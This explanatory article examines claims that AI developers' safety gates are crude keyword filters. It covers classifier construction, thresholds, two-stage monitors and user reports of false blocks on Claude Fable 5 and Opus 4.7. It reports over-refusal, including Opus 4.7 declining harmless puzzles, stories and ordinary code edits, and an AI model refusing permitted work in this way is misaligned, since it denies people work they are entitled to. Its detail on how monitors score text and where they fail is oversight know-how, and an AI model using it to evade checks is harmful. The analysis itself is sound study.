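# Accusations that an AI developer's safety filters are crude keyword matching, and the evidence they need

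## What the accusation says, and how safety gates on AI models work

Companies that sell access to large AI models usually run them with automated checks. A safety gate is a check that can block a user's request, cut off an answer partway, or pass the request to a weaker model. Developers build gates because a model that can help a pharmacist or a network administrator could also help someone make a poison or break into a bank's computers, and because models trained to decline dangerous requests do not always decline them.

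Safety gates also block harmless requests, and the affected users often conclude that the gate must be a keyword filter, a program that fires whenever a text contains a word from a fixed list. Because it ignores meaning, a keyword filter cannot distinguish instructions for making a toxin from advice on avoiding one. The large developers say they instead use classifiers, smaller AI systems that have learned from examples to score text for a kind of risk. A classifier fires when the score passes a threshold the developer has chosen.

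The best-documented dispute concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic's launch statement listed gates for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival product. When a gate fired, an older, less capable Claude model answered instead, which is called a fallback.

Complaints followed quickly. In SecurityWeek's *Industry Reactions to Claude Fable 5*, Varin Khera, chief technology officer of the security company SECStrike.ai, said that "terms central to routine defensive work like CVEs and impact analysis" often set off the fallback in the company's tests. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws.) The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said in a post, reported in the news story *It blocked us at 'hello'*, that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. The same story lists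 a bug report that Fable 5 refused to help edit the résumé of an application security architect. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a case in which the question "What is protein?" set off a downgrade but got a normal answer soon afterwards.

Unutmaz's post is close to a pure keyword accusation, but it is a guess about a mechanism that outsiders cannot inspect. These users observed that a request with a certain word in it failed. A word list would produce that result, but so would a classifier that scores biology text too high, or a rule that deliberately covers most of a subject, as Anthropic had announced for biology and chemistry. The protein question later went through, but that doesn't show which mechanism was used, since Anthropic could have deleted a word or adjusted a classifier. Khera also took Anthropic to have reported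 a false positive rate of about 5%, a false positive being a blocked request that the gate isn't meant to block. Anthropic's figure was "less than 5%", and it was the share of sessions in which the gates fired at all, rightly or wrongly.

### Where a request can stop

The crudest gate is a fixed word list. Software compares the incoming text with the list, and any match triggers the gate. A list needs no training and costs almost nothing to run. The developer chooses the message users see after a match and could use the same message for a classifier, so the wording of a block notice is poor evidence of which kind of gate produced it.

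An input classifier scores the request before the main model begins to answer. For Fable 5, what the user sees when the classifier flags a request depends on the product and its settings. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a user of the ordinary apps sees a notice that the conversation has switched to a weaker model, and the reply is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model. A few kinds of request, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, are blocked with no fallback. The classifier also scores files, memory and search results, so the user may not have written the text that triggered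 it.

When a request is flagged, programmers who use the model through its API, the interface by which one piece of software calls another, receive a technically successful response with a stop reason in place of an answer, unless they have set up a fallback themselves. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an account of independent tests of Fable 5, describes how this confused evaluators. The same flag that led to an outright refusal through the API led to an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

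An output classifier scores the answer while the main model is still producing it. If the classifier blocks the answer, the user sees the reply begin and then stop. On Fable 5, the user also pays for the part that appeared.

The main model may also decline in its own words because it was trained to. This is a model refusal, and it doesn't require a separate gate. It usually reads like any other reply and can be easy to miss. For example, in the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, which browses and uses software on a user's behalf, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use biology, meaning work with both protective and harmful uses. A user who asks about dual-use biology may get a vague overview and never learn that a safety rule shaped it.

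People who blame "the filter" for every refusal will often be wrong, because the model itself also refuses requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, through Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model itself refused 3.6% of them, and the input and output classifiers around it blocked a further 3.4%, so about half of the failures on that set came from the model rather than the classifiers.

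A router is software that decides which of several models will answer. Routers complicate matters because developers also use them for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and the user's stated wishes. Once a user reaches a usage limit, a smaller version takes over. This may look like a downgrade to the user, even if no safety check was triggered. Fable 5's fallback changes the model for safety reasons, and the notice and label in the apps make the change visible.

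Finally, the restriction may apply to the account. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes "enhanced safety filters", more sensitive settings of the company's detection models, which it may temporarily apply to users who repeatedly break its rules. The filters could then block a prompt from such a user that they would allow from a colleague. OpenAI bans accounts that try to use ChatGPT agent to create a biological threat, and in extreme cases may notify the police. Vetted users in a trusted access programme, by contrast, get a model with looser gates.

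Developers run several safety gates at once. In September 2026 OpenAI said the safeguards for its Astra model combined trained refusals, further protections against misuse, monitoring that can halt unauthorised activity, and restricted access to the strongest cybersecurity functions. An accusation about "the filter" in such a product could refer to at least four different safeguards.

### From written rules to a score

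Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published the fullest description of how a developer makes one of these classifiers. The developer first writes, without using AI, a plain-language list of rules for what content the classifier should stop and what it should let through. The paper calls this list a constitution. In the example for chemical weapons, forbidden content includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production, while permitted content includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry.

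The longer version of the permitted list is more relevant to the suspicion of word matching. It includes purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production, increasing one's concentration at work and developing release systems for a computer program. These topics have nothing to do with weapons, but they share vocabulary with the forbidden list or with the way people talk about weapons, and the overlap looks deliberate. A classifier that learned to flag "purification" would misclassify those training examples, and training would push it away from relying on the word.

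Next the developer needs examples, far more than people could write by hand. Sharma and colleagues had a language model without safety training write requests covering every category in the constitution, then write both harmful and harmless answers. They produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and changing the surrounding instructions, and added a pool of harmless material. When an early classifier kept blocking a harmless topic, they could add it to the permitted list and train again. Preliminary experiments suggested that this reduced false positives.

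However, a developer can fail to teach a classifier to separate a topic from a threat, the distinction critics care about most, simply because clean examples of it are hard to make. For its earlier classifiers, the team also generated innocent questions about dangerous subjects, such as what sarin gas is and whether international law bans chemical weapons. Such questions are exactly the examples that teach this distinction. The team left them out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples were so close to the forbidden categories that they interfered with training. The permitted list still covered very basic information about chemical weapons.

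Training comes third. The developer takes an existing language model, in this case a small one called Claude 3.5 Haiku, and adjusts it until its judgements match the labels on the examples. The input classifier receives the whole request wrapped in a description of the task, and its prediction of the next words supplies the verdict. The output classifier works differently, since it has to act before the answer is complete. After each token (a word or a piece of one) it produces a number z, and a standard formula turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

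score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The score estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, given the part produced so far. If the score passes the threshold at any token, the system stops the answer there.

The phrase "at any token" matters to the keyword accusation because a system that acts on the highest score in a long text can act on one bad reading, which might come from one word. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn that a single token with a spuriously high reading could flag an entire harmless text. To address this, they average the readings over 16 consecutive tokens during training and use a similar running average when the system is in service.

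Some invented numbers show the effect of averaging. Suppose fifteen tokens in a row each give z = −4, a score of about 0.02, and the sixteenth is an alarming word with z = +6. That word alone scores above 0.99, which would exceed nearly any threshold. But the average of the sixteen values is about −3.4, which gives a score of about 0.03, so the gate does not fire. If the whole passage reads as suspicious, the average stays high and the gate fires. Averaging therefore prevents false alarms from an isolated word, but it helps much less when every sentence is about tumours or software flaws, as in the writing of oncologists and security engineers.

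Cunningham and colleagues fixed a related fault in the training itself. Two texts can share an innocent opening even if one later turns harmful. Ordinary training gives every token the label of the full text, so the classifier is trained on that opening once as "harmful" and once as "harmless" and learns to score it at about 0.5. In the 2026 system, training gives more weight to the tokens the classifier scores as most likely to be harmful, so a harmless opening can keep its low score.

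Both papers concern earlier Claude models, but Anthropic says that the gates on Fable 5 extend this work, and it describes using the same method for later changes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to spell out benign uses, produced new training data from it and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. Retraining can also increase false positives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new cybersecurity classifier, trained to block one reported method of getting round the gate, would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. These are a developer's statements about its own product and can't prove that no word list sits somewhere in the system, but they do describe a gate whose behaviour changes through retraining.

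### Choosing the threshold

Someone has to choose the classifier score above which a request is blocked. The numbers below are invented. Every row uses the same good but imperfect classifier on 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful and 990 are harmless.

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed (of 10) | Harmless requests blocked (of 990) | Harmless share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 2 | 25% |
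| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 99 | 91% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 catches the last four harmful requests and blocks 97 more harmless ones. Even in the middle row, most of the blocked requests are harmless, because harmful requests are so rare. A user whose request is among the 99 harmless ones blocked in the bottom row will probably conclude that the gate is stupid, but only the threshold has changed since the top row, where the same classifier let 97 of those requests through.

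Engineers describe this trade-off with two measures. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the gate catches, and precision is the share of its blocks that are correct. In the middle row, recall is 9 out of 10, or 0.90, and precision is 9 out of 29, or 0.31.

Developers differ in whether they first limit false positives or first decide how much harmful content a filter must catch. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that stopped the most attacks within three limits on false positives: at most 0.5 percentage points added on WildChat conversations with several turns, at most 5% on single-turn ones, and at most 5 points added on OR-Bench, a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal, the blocking or declining of harmless requests. OpenAI required a recall of at least 0.95 from the first of its biology checks on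 ChatGPT agent and accepted the resulting precision. It wrote that its safeguards would "sometimes accidentally prevent safe uses of the product". Anthropic made a similar choice for Fable 5 when it set the gates to catch many requests it considered probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin.

### A cheap check, then a careful one

Running a careful classifier on every message takes a lot of compute, and almost every message is harmless. Several developers therefore use two stages. A fast check screens every message and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. The fast check can flag many harmless messages by mistake because it only escalates them.

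OpenAI's biology monitor for ChatGPT agent has two tiers. The first is a fast classifier that checks only whether the text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model sorts the text into one of the company's written categories, if any apply. One category covers weapons assistance with almost no legitimate use. Another covers practical help with designing, modifying or growing self-replicating biological agents, even when the purpose is a vaccine. The mildest covers general scientific explanation. The monitor checks user messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

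OpenAI published recall and precision for both tiers:

| Check | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from everything else | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous biology from other biology | 0.838 | 0.647 |

About a quarter of what the topic classifier passed on was not biology. These errors affect users little, because the second-tier monitor must also flag the content. The monitor's precision matters more because its mistakes do reach users, and about 35% of what it flagged did not belong in the dangerous categories. However, OpenAI measured this on a deliberately hard set of borderline cases and past failures, so the rate on everyday biology questions could be very different.

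The topic tier of such a system most resembles what critics describe. It responds to subject matter, and a question containing "protein" is about biology. If a developer blocked requests based on this first tier alone, users would find that the gate reacts to a topic's vocabulary, even though its code contains no word list.

Anthropic's 2026 design has a different first stage, which screens for harmful exchanges rather than for a topic. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed while producing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The classifier scores the answer together with the question, so it can catch a harmful answer that would look innocent by itself.

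The team ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. That is about 110 escalations and one refusal flag per 2,000 queries.

The second stage doesn't simply overrule the first, however. The final score is a blend:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

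The probe still carries slightly more than half the weight in the combined score. If it scores a harmless exchange at +4, the classifier's score must be about −4.9 or lower to bring the total below zero. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. They kept it because it needed almost no extra compute and because its mistakes differed from the classifiers' mistakes, so the pair stopped more attacks than either alone. Some of the false alarms scientists encounter may result from this arrangement.

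### Refusals on ordinary traffic

The two Anthropic papers give refusal rates for seven versions of the Constitutional Classifiers. All the figures come from traffic on Anthropic's own services, and most of that traffic has nothing to do with weapons.

| Version | Source | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype built for maximum robustness | Sharma and colleagues | about 44% |
| Improved version covering the same dangers | Sharma and colleagues | about 1.74% |
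| Improved version for chemical weapons only | Sharma and colleagues | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Separate input and output classifiers | Cunningham and colleagues | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | Cunningham and colleagues | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | Cunningham and colleagues | 0.036% |
| Two-stage version with a probe | Cunningham and colleagues | 0.050% |

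The prototype's 44% block rate would have made it unusable as a product. But it was a trained classifier based on a written constitution, so a high block rate alone doesn't show that a filter is a word list. Sharma and colleagues attribute the rate to a design and thresholds that put robustness first. The improved version had a longer list of permitted topics, new thresholds and more varied training data. Because all three changed at once, nobody can say how much of the drop to 1.74% came from the thresholds.

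Cunningham and colleagues later reported a fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, where it was an increase of about 19 refusals across 5,000 conversations. In their own side-by-side comparison, the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the new design accounts for a much smaller improvement than the headline figures suggest. Two of the intermediate versions refused even less than the final one, but the final one required less computation and resisted attacks better.

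An average over all traffic also obscures how often a gate blocks the people most likely to complain. Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical-weapons classifiers on harmless chemistry exam questions. The false positive rate was 1.50% on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 26.05% on questions from GPQA, a much harder set written by specialists. The same gate added 0.38 percentage points of refusals for the general public.

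The authors attribute this to a lack of understanding, since a small classifier may not have the knowledge needed to judge technical text. Their evidence is that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of the chemistry questions at the same level of robustness. A list of chemical names might also flag hard questions more often, because they contain more unusual names, but enlarging the list would not make it better at understanding chemistry. A chemist whose question is blocked sees only a page of reagents and a block, so it is natural to call the gate a "keyword filter".

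## Stating the accusation so that it can be tested

People who call a safety gate "crude" may mean that its mechanism matches words and ignores their meaning. They may mean that it is inaccurate and blocks too many harmless requests that its own rule allows. Or they may object to the policy, because the rule itself covers too much harmless work.

Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. A filter that blocks only requests containing the chemical name of one nerve agent is keyword matching, but it would block few harmless requests, and few people would call its rule too broad. Anthropic's 2025 prototype, a trained classifier, failed only on accuracy, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent can be right to flag a vaccine researcher under the company's biology rule, in which case the researcher's objection is to the rule.

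In computer security, a complaint about a blocked request may concern the filter's policy or its accuracy. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists two kinds of work that are blocked by default. Ransomware development and mass data theft stay blocked for everyone, but exploiting software flaws and building offensive security tools count as dual use, so professionals can apply for an exemption. A tester blocked while writing an exploit for a client therefore has a complaint about policy, while a web developer blocked while changing a button's colour has one about accuracy. A later version of the page makes some accuracy complaints easier to judge because it lists work that stays open to all users, including secure code review and patching known flaws.

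The three claims also need different evidence. Testing the mechanism requires changing the words of a request while keeping its meaning, and changing its meaning while keeping its words. Testing accuracy requires choosing a set of harmless requests before knowing which will fail, then reporting the share that the filter blocks. Judging the policy requires the written rule and an argument about its drawbacks and what it prevents, which test prompts can't settle, however many are run.

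A developer can concede one claim without conceding the others. In June 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users "may experience more false positives as we refine these classifiers". The spokesperson was conceding a point about accuracy and also described the mechanism as a classifier, but the statement contains no evidence for that description.

A testable accusation names the product, the date, the suspected word and a result that would prove the accuser wrong. The IT news site it-daily came close when it reported that Fable 5 blocks a request or falls back if the prompt or project files contain terms such as "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" or "hook". If that is literally true, a harmless file containing "hook" should also trigger a block or fallback. React, a common toolkit for building web pages, has standard functions called hooks, so blocking that word would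 affect a great many web developers. But the developers it-daily describes as particularly affected do low-level programming in C, C++ and Rust. "Unsafe" is part of the Rust language, and low-level programmers use hooks to intercept what other software is doing. This work is close to computer security, so its subject could explain the blocks as well as the words could.

The accuser also has to say what counts as a block. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reports an engineer's complaint that Claude models sabotage machine-learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade such answers when the model is in use, but had limited some AI research skills when it trained Fable 5.2. If so, a user could get a poor answer that no filter caused, and testing trigger words would not reveal the reason.

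### Seven explanations for one blocked request

Suppose a student asks, "Which flaw does this exploit use?" and gets a block notice. A literal word list containing "exploit" would cause this block. The list might include a regular expression, a pattern that also catches variants such as "exploits" and "exploited". A trained classifier could produce the same block if "exploit" had appeared mostly in the harmful examples it learned from, so that the word raises the score but doesn't decide it alone. Or the developer may have trained the classifier to catch the whole subject of software attacks, in which case the student's choice of words hardly matters. A low threshold could also block the question even if it scored only modestly.

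The remaining explanations have less to do with the question. The main model may have declined by itself. The gate may have reacted to text the student never saw, such as a file that the software attached. Or something may have broken. For example, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that an update on July 9, 2026 made the safety check in OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as attempted data theft.

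Three further questions help to separate these explanations. The first, "Which weakness does this program take advantage of?", asks about the same topic without the word "exploit". The second, "How can a small hotel exploit the low season?", uses the word in an unrelated topic. The third is the student's original question, sent again unchanged.

| Explanation | Words change, topic stays | Topic changes, words stay | Same request repeated |
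|---|---|---|---|
| Literal word list | Passes once the listed word is gone | Blocked | Blocked every time |
| Trained classifier that leans on trigger words | Passes more often | Blocked more often than similar text without the words | Usually the same result |
| Classifier meant to cover a whole topic | Blocked | Passes | Usually the same result |
| Low threshold | Some wordings blocked, with no single word responsible | Mostly passes, with stray blocks | May vary if the score is near the threshold |
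| The model's own refusal | Depends on the purpose the new wording suggests | Usually passes | May vary, because the model's replies vary |
| Text the user did not see | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked while that text remains, passes without it |
| Fault | Usually no effect | Usually no effect | Varies with the software version or product, and stops after a fix |

More than one row can apply at once. A low threshold makes every weakness of a trained classifier more visible. A word list can match a word in a hidden file, in which case rewording the question would have no effect and the result would look like the hidden-text row. So the comparison only works in a fresh session with as little attached text as possible.

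In the repetition column, varying results count against a word list on the input only if everything sent was identical. A word list gives the same result for the same text, but when a person repeats a message in one conversation, the software sends the earlier messages along with it, so the full text is different. Even in a fresh session, an output classifier's result may vary because it scores the model's answer, which may differ from one attempt to the next.

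Without such comparisons, even a close observer can give contradictory explanations. yurukusa (2026), a developer who maintains free add-ons for Claude Code, blames the build-up of security vocabulary over a session in the guide *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?*. But yurukusa's *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"* says the blocks of June 2026 are "not driven by your vocabulary", because they hit routine edits and even "hi". The two guides may describe different faults. They may also describe one filter that reacts to vocabulary from earlier in the session rather than in the latest message.

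### The complaints about Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). A week later, the technology news site The Register called the model an "overzealous query cop", based on complaints on GitHub, where Claude Code users report faults. According to yurukusa, The Register found two or three complaints a month about policy blocks in mid-2025 and more than 30 in April 2026. SC Media's summary of the same coverage, *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, dates the start of the sharp rise to October 2025.

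Those dates weaken the case against Opus 4.7 in particular. The rise began about six months before the release. The April total also includes two weeks in which only Anthropic's early testers could have used the model, and The Register's story appeared on April 23, a week after the release.

According to SC Media, the blocked work included ordinary software conversations, computational structural biology (working out the shapes of proteins and other molecules by computer) and teaching material for cybersecurity. Claude also refused Russian prompts, and some users with an approved exemption for security work found that the exemption had no effect through the API.

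These cases support different explanations. A list of English words would not match a Russian prompt, although it could match English text that the software had added. The teaching material might contain exploit exercises, which Anthropic's rule blocks by default, so policy could explain that block. The missing exemptions may be unrelated to how a filter classifies text, because Anthropic ties each approval to one organisation's account and a user signed in under another account gets no exemption. The company also acknowledges that "approved users may still experience blocks on legitimate work".

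In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, users of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, reported blocks on ordinary work. One was building a web calculator. Another was scheduling work on an assembly line, and even "hello!" was blocked. A Cursor employee replied that the cyber safeguards were stricter than for Opus 4.6 and that the filter "looks at the full chat context and the codebase". Cursor doesn't run the filter, so this explanation is second-hand, but it would explain how a greeting could be blocked.

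Another user in the thread was working on software that analyses surveillance footage. The message "Go ahead." failed repeatedly until the user added a paragraph about the purpose of the work. If a word list had caused the block, adding text would not have helped, because the listed word would still have been there. The explanation could have changed the output of a classifier that weighs the whole conversation, or of the main model. But the user also rebuilt the context, and may have unknowingly removed the text that triggered the block. Someone else's warning in the same thread, that "reverse engineer" is an "off limits prompt phrase", is a clear keyword theory, but the person who gave it doesn't describe trying the same request without the phrase.

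The reports disagree about whether repeating a prompt gives the same result. A bug report in *Claude opus 4.7* (2026) describes trivial edits, such as changing a setting from true to false, that failed with "increasing frequency" when the user repeated the same prompt, possibly because the conversation was getting longer. flyingpenguin's *Claude Opus 4.7 Chokes, Ignores Memory and Burns Tokens* calls the block on a prompt with an 1840 antislavery cartoon a "reproducible error". A third user, quoted in ClawdBytes' *Claude Code's Phantom Policy Blocks Are Frustrating Developers* (2026), found the trigger "totally random" after a command to show a script's help text failed. Apparent randomness isn't good evidence against a word list, because a word list applied to files the user hasn't looked at would also seem random.

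Some of the April refusals came from a hidden instruction. According to rentierdigital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, Claude Code added a warning whenever the model opened a file. The warning said that the file might contain malware and that the model should check for it, and it ended: "You MUST refuse to improve or augment the code." Whoever wrote the warning evidently meant this order to apply only to malware, but the last sentence doesn't repeat that condition. Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than Opus 4.6 did, and rentierdigital argues that it therefore applied the order to every file. One user ran five copies of the model on parts of one job, and three refused while two finished.

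This would be a model refusal caused by text the user did not see, and it could have happened without a classifier. Anthropic has not confirmed the explanation, as rentierdigital acknowledges, and others describe a narrower fault. claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026), a summary of the release notes for April 22, lists a fix for secondary agents that wrongly raised a malware warning when they ran on a different model from the main agent. The two accounts may concern the same problem. In either case, a badly worded sentence in Anthropic's own software could have caused the April refusals that a user blamed on a keyword filter.

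One before-and-after report does point to a change in the gate. A user cited by rentierdigital was doing authorised work for a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to find its security flaws. The work ran on Opus 4.6 on April 15 but failed on the same model on April 17, so the new cyber safeguards are the most likely cause. The thread *Latest upgrade / Request blocked by Anthropic / Linux 3.4.20* supports this, since it includes an Opus 4.6 block labelled "cyber_policy_review". But bug-bounty work often involves exploiting flaws, which the rule covers, so the report is better evidence of a strict policy than of a bad detector.

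The only figures based on a known number of requests come from Lech Mazur, who tests many models. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*. Opus 4.7 refused more than half of the puzzles in a test based on Connections, a New York Times game in which players sort words into groups. It also refused 13% of requests in a short-story test. These prompts were harmless, so the results are good evidence of over-refusal on puzzles and stories, though not on programming. Mazur's figures don't distinguish requests blocked by a gate from requests the model refused.

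A word list is a poor explanation for the puzzle result. To catch half of the puzzles, the list would need to include fairly ordinary words, so it would also block a large share of everybody's requests. Yet thezvi also quotes a user who hadn't seen any problem with refusals, and notes that Anthropic denies an over-refusal problem in its model card and that Opus 4.7 scored 71.6 on a free-speech test, up from 49.6 for Opus 4.6. If those tests ran without the separate gates, the model could have become more willing to answer while the product blocked more.

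The April evidence supports the accuracy claim. Users described blocks on calculators, schedules and one-word edits, none of which falls within Anthropic's published categories, and Mazur measured a high rate of blocks on one unusual kind of prompt. We don't know how often the gates blocked ordinary programming. Anthropic's page confirms that the policy covers legitimate security work, but judging whether it covers too much requires knowing how many attacks the rule prevents, which the complaints don't show. There is almost no evidence for the mechanism claim, and no user in these reports changed one word of a prompt while keeping everything else the same.

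### Why counting complaints says little

A rise from two or three complaints to more than 30 looks dramatic, at ten times or more. But the number of complaints depends on three quantities, and only one of them describes the gate:

complaints = requests × share wrongly blocked × share of those blocks that users report

The invented figures below produce a similar rise with no change in accuracy at all.

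| | Mid-2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Share wrongly blocked | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Wrong blocks | 100 | 300 |
| Share reported | 2.5% | 10% |
| Complaints | 2.5 | 30 |

The GitHub count doesn't include the number of users or requests, so nobody can calculate the share blocked from it. Complaints could rise even while the filter was improving, if use of the product grew quickly enough.

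The share of users who report a block can change for reasons unrelated to the filter. Claude users were already annoyed before Opus 4.7 came out. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes weeks in which people on X, GitHub and Reddit swapped examples to work out why Claude seemed to have got worse. People who are already looking for faults and know where others post them are more likely to report a block.

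A new error message can have the same effect. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* reproduces a Claude Code notice that attributes the error to cyber restrictions and links to a form for requesting an adjustment. A user who sees it knows that a policy check caused the failure and has an exact phrase to search for. When a model declines in its own words, the user may rephrase the question and move on. The form could also reduce complaints on GitHub by directing some of them to Anthropic instead.

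Duplicates also distort the total. The Cursor complaint *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* and the report about changing true to false each appear as a separate thread and again, word for word, in the longer thread about Usage Policy blocks, so adding up posts from both places would count each of them twice. On GitHub, yurukusa asks users to add their cases to an existing report instead of opening another. This removes duplicates, but it can also mean that ten affected people are counted as one report.

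The number of refusals depends on what is counted. The Register's total for April was a little over 30 reports of policy violations, while rentierdigital speaks of "hundreds of issues" about agents refusing to edit code they had just read. Someone could quote either number as the count of Claude's refusals that month.

A complaint also records only the user's view of the request. One person in the Cursor thread decided that Opus 4.7 "was right in blocking my request", because the project could have looked like an attempt to build bias into a system. Most people who disagree with a block have no reason to examine it that closely, and a reader can't do so from the complaint alone.

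Complaints can still reveal a real problem, even when users misjudge its cause. During the same spring, many users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to save computing power. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the company at first found these reports hard to tell from normal variation and could not reproduce the faults. It eventually found three causes, none of which concerned safety gates. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster, a bug had made Claude lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and an instruction to write shorter replies had reduced coding quality. By this account, Claude Code had got worse, but not because Anthropic was trying to save computing power.

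Anthropic credited the people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. For complaints about blocks, yurukusa similarly recommends providing the exact text of one message that passes and one that fails, and the request IDs, which Anthropic's staff can look up.

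## Finding out which part of the system acted, and on what text

On June 9, 2026, the day Claude Fable 5 came out, Mike Famulare reported on GitHub (report number 66657) that typing "hello!" had set off its safety classifier. Famulare is a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes from his report.

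According to Famulare, the input classifier fired on the first turn of "essentially every session on my account", and Claude Code then switched to Claude Opus 4.8. In one of those sessions he typed only the greeting. Claude hadn't opened a file or used a tool, and none of his own code was in the conversation. Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a post by a company that sells code-review software, adds that the greeting failed in six consecutive sessions.

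Anthropic had said that its gates fired in less than 5% of sessions. If each of Famulare's sessions had carried an independent 5% risk, the chance of six failures in a row would have been 0.05^6, or 1 in 64 million. So something that all six sessions shared set the gate off, rather than bad luck. It can't have been the greeting alone, because then everyone who said hello to Fable 5 would have set off the gate.

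That left the text that Claude Code attaches to every request. According to Hyrax, Famulare concluded that the classifier was scoring this fixed text, which consisted of Claude Code's standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools, and the names of the data sources he had connected. One data source was called `IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections`. IHME is the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which publishes estimates of how much death and disability each disease causes. Its figures are little help in growing a virus, but the name reads like epidemiology.

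This is a reasonable argument by elimination, but neither Claburn nor Hyrax mentions the obvious next test, disconnecting the disease data and saying hello again. Without that test, the name is only a possible cause. Claude Code's standing instructions can't be the whole cause, because every user sends them and most sessions worked, but they may have raised the score so close to the threshold that a few words about disease pushed it over. The switch also doesn't prove that the biology classifier fired. At the time, Claude Code sent every flagged Fable 5 request to the same Opus model, so a cybersecurity flag would have caused the same switch.

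A second greeting case doesn't fit Famulare's explanation very well. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026) describes report 66587, in which a developer typed "hi", got a greeting back from Fable 5, and only then saw the conversation drop to Opus 4.8. An input classifier that flagged the attached text should have stopped the request before any greeting appeared. An output classifier may have acted instead, or Claude Code may have sent a further request that failed. Several other users reproduced the downgrade. The IHME name can't explain it for any who had no disease data connected, but the article doesn't describe their set-ups.

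An Anthropic spokesperson told The Register that the company had made its safeguards too stringent and was working to reduce false positives in biology. This general admission neither confirms nor rejects Famulare's analysis.

### What Claude Code sends with a greeting

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the program around it has to send everything the model needs each time, which for a coding tool is a lot of text. The model can use a tool only if the request describes it, so Claude Code sends each tool's name, purpose and accepted inputs. Users can add outside tools and databases through MCP servers, which use an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (Anthropic, *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*). Famulare's disease data came through one of these servers.

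The first request of a session also carries material from the user's project. Anthropic's *Model configuration* mentions two examples: CLAUDE.md, a file where users write standing notes for Claude, and the git status, which lists the files changed since the last saved version. Anthropic warns there that a project with security or biology material can set off the classifier "on that context alone", before the user has sent anything unusual.

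The warning appeared soon after the complaint. Within about two days of the launch, mcp.directory's guide *Fable 5 in Claude Code* repeated it from Anthropic's documentation and told readers that "your config is now classifier input". Anthropic has therefore confirmed that attached text can cause a fallback on the first message, but not that it caused Famulare's.

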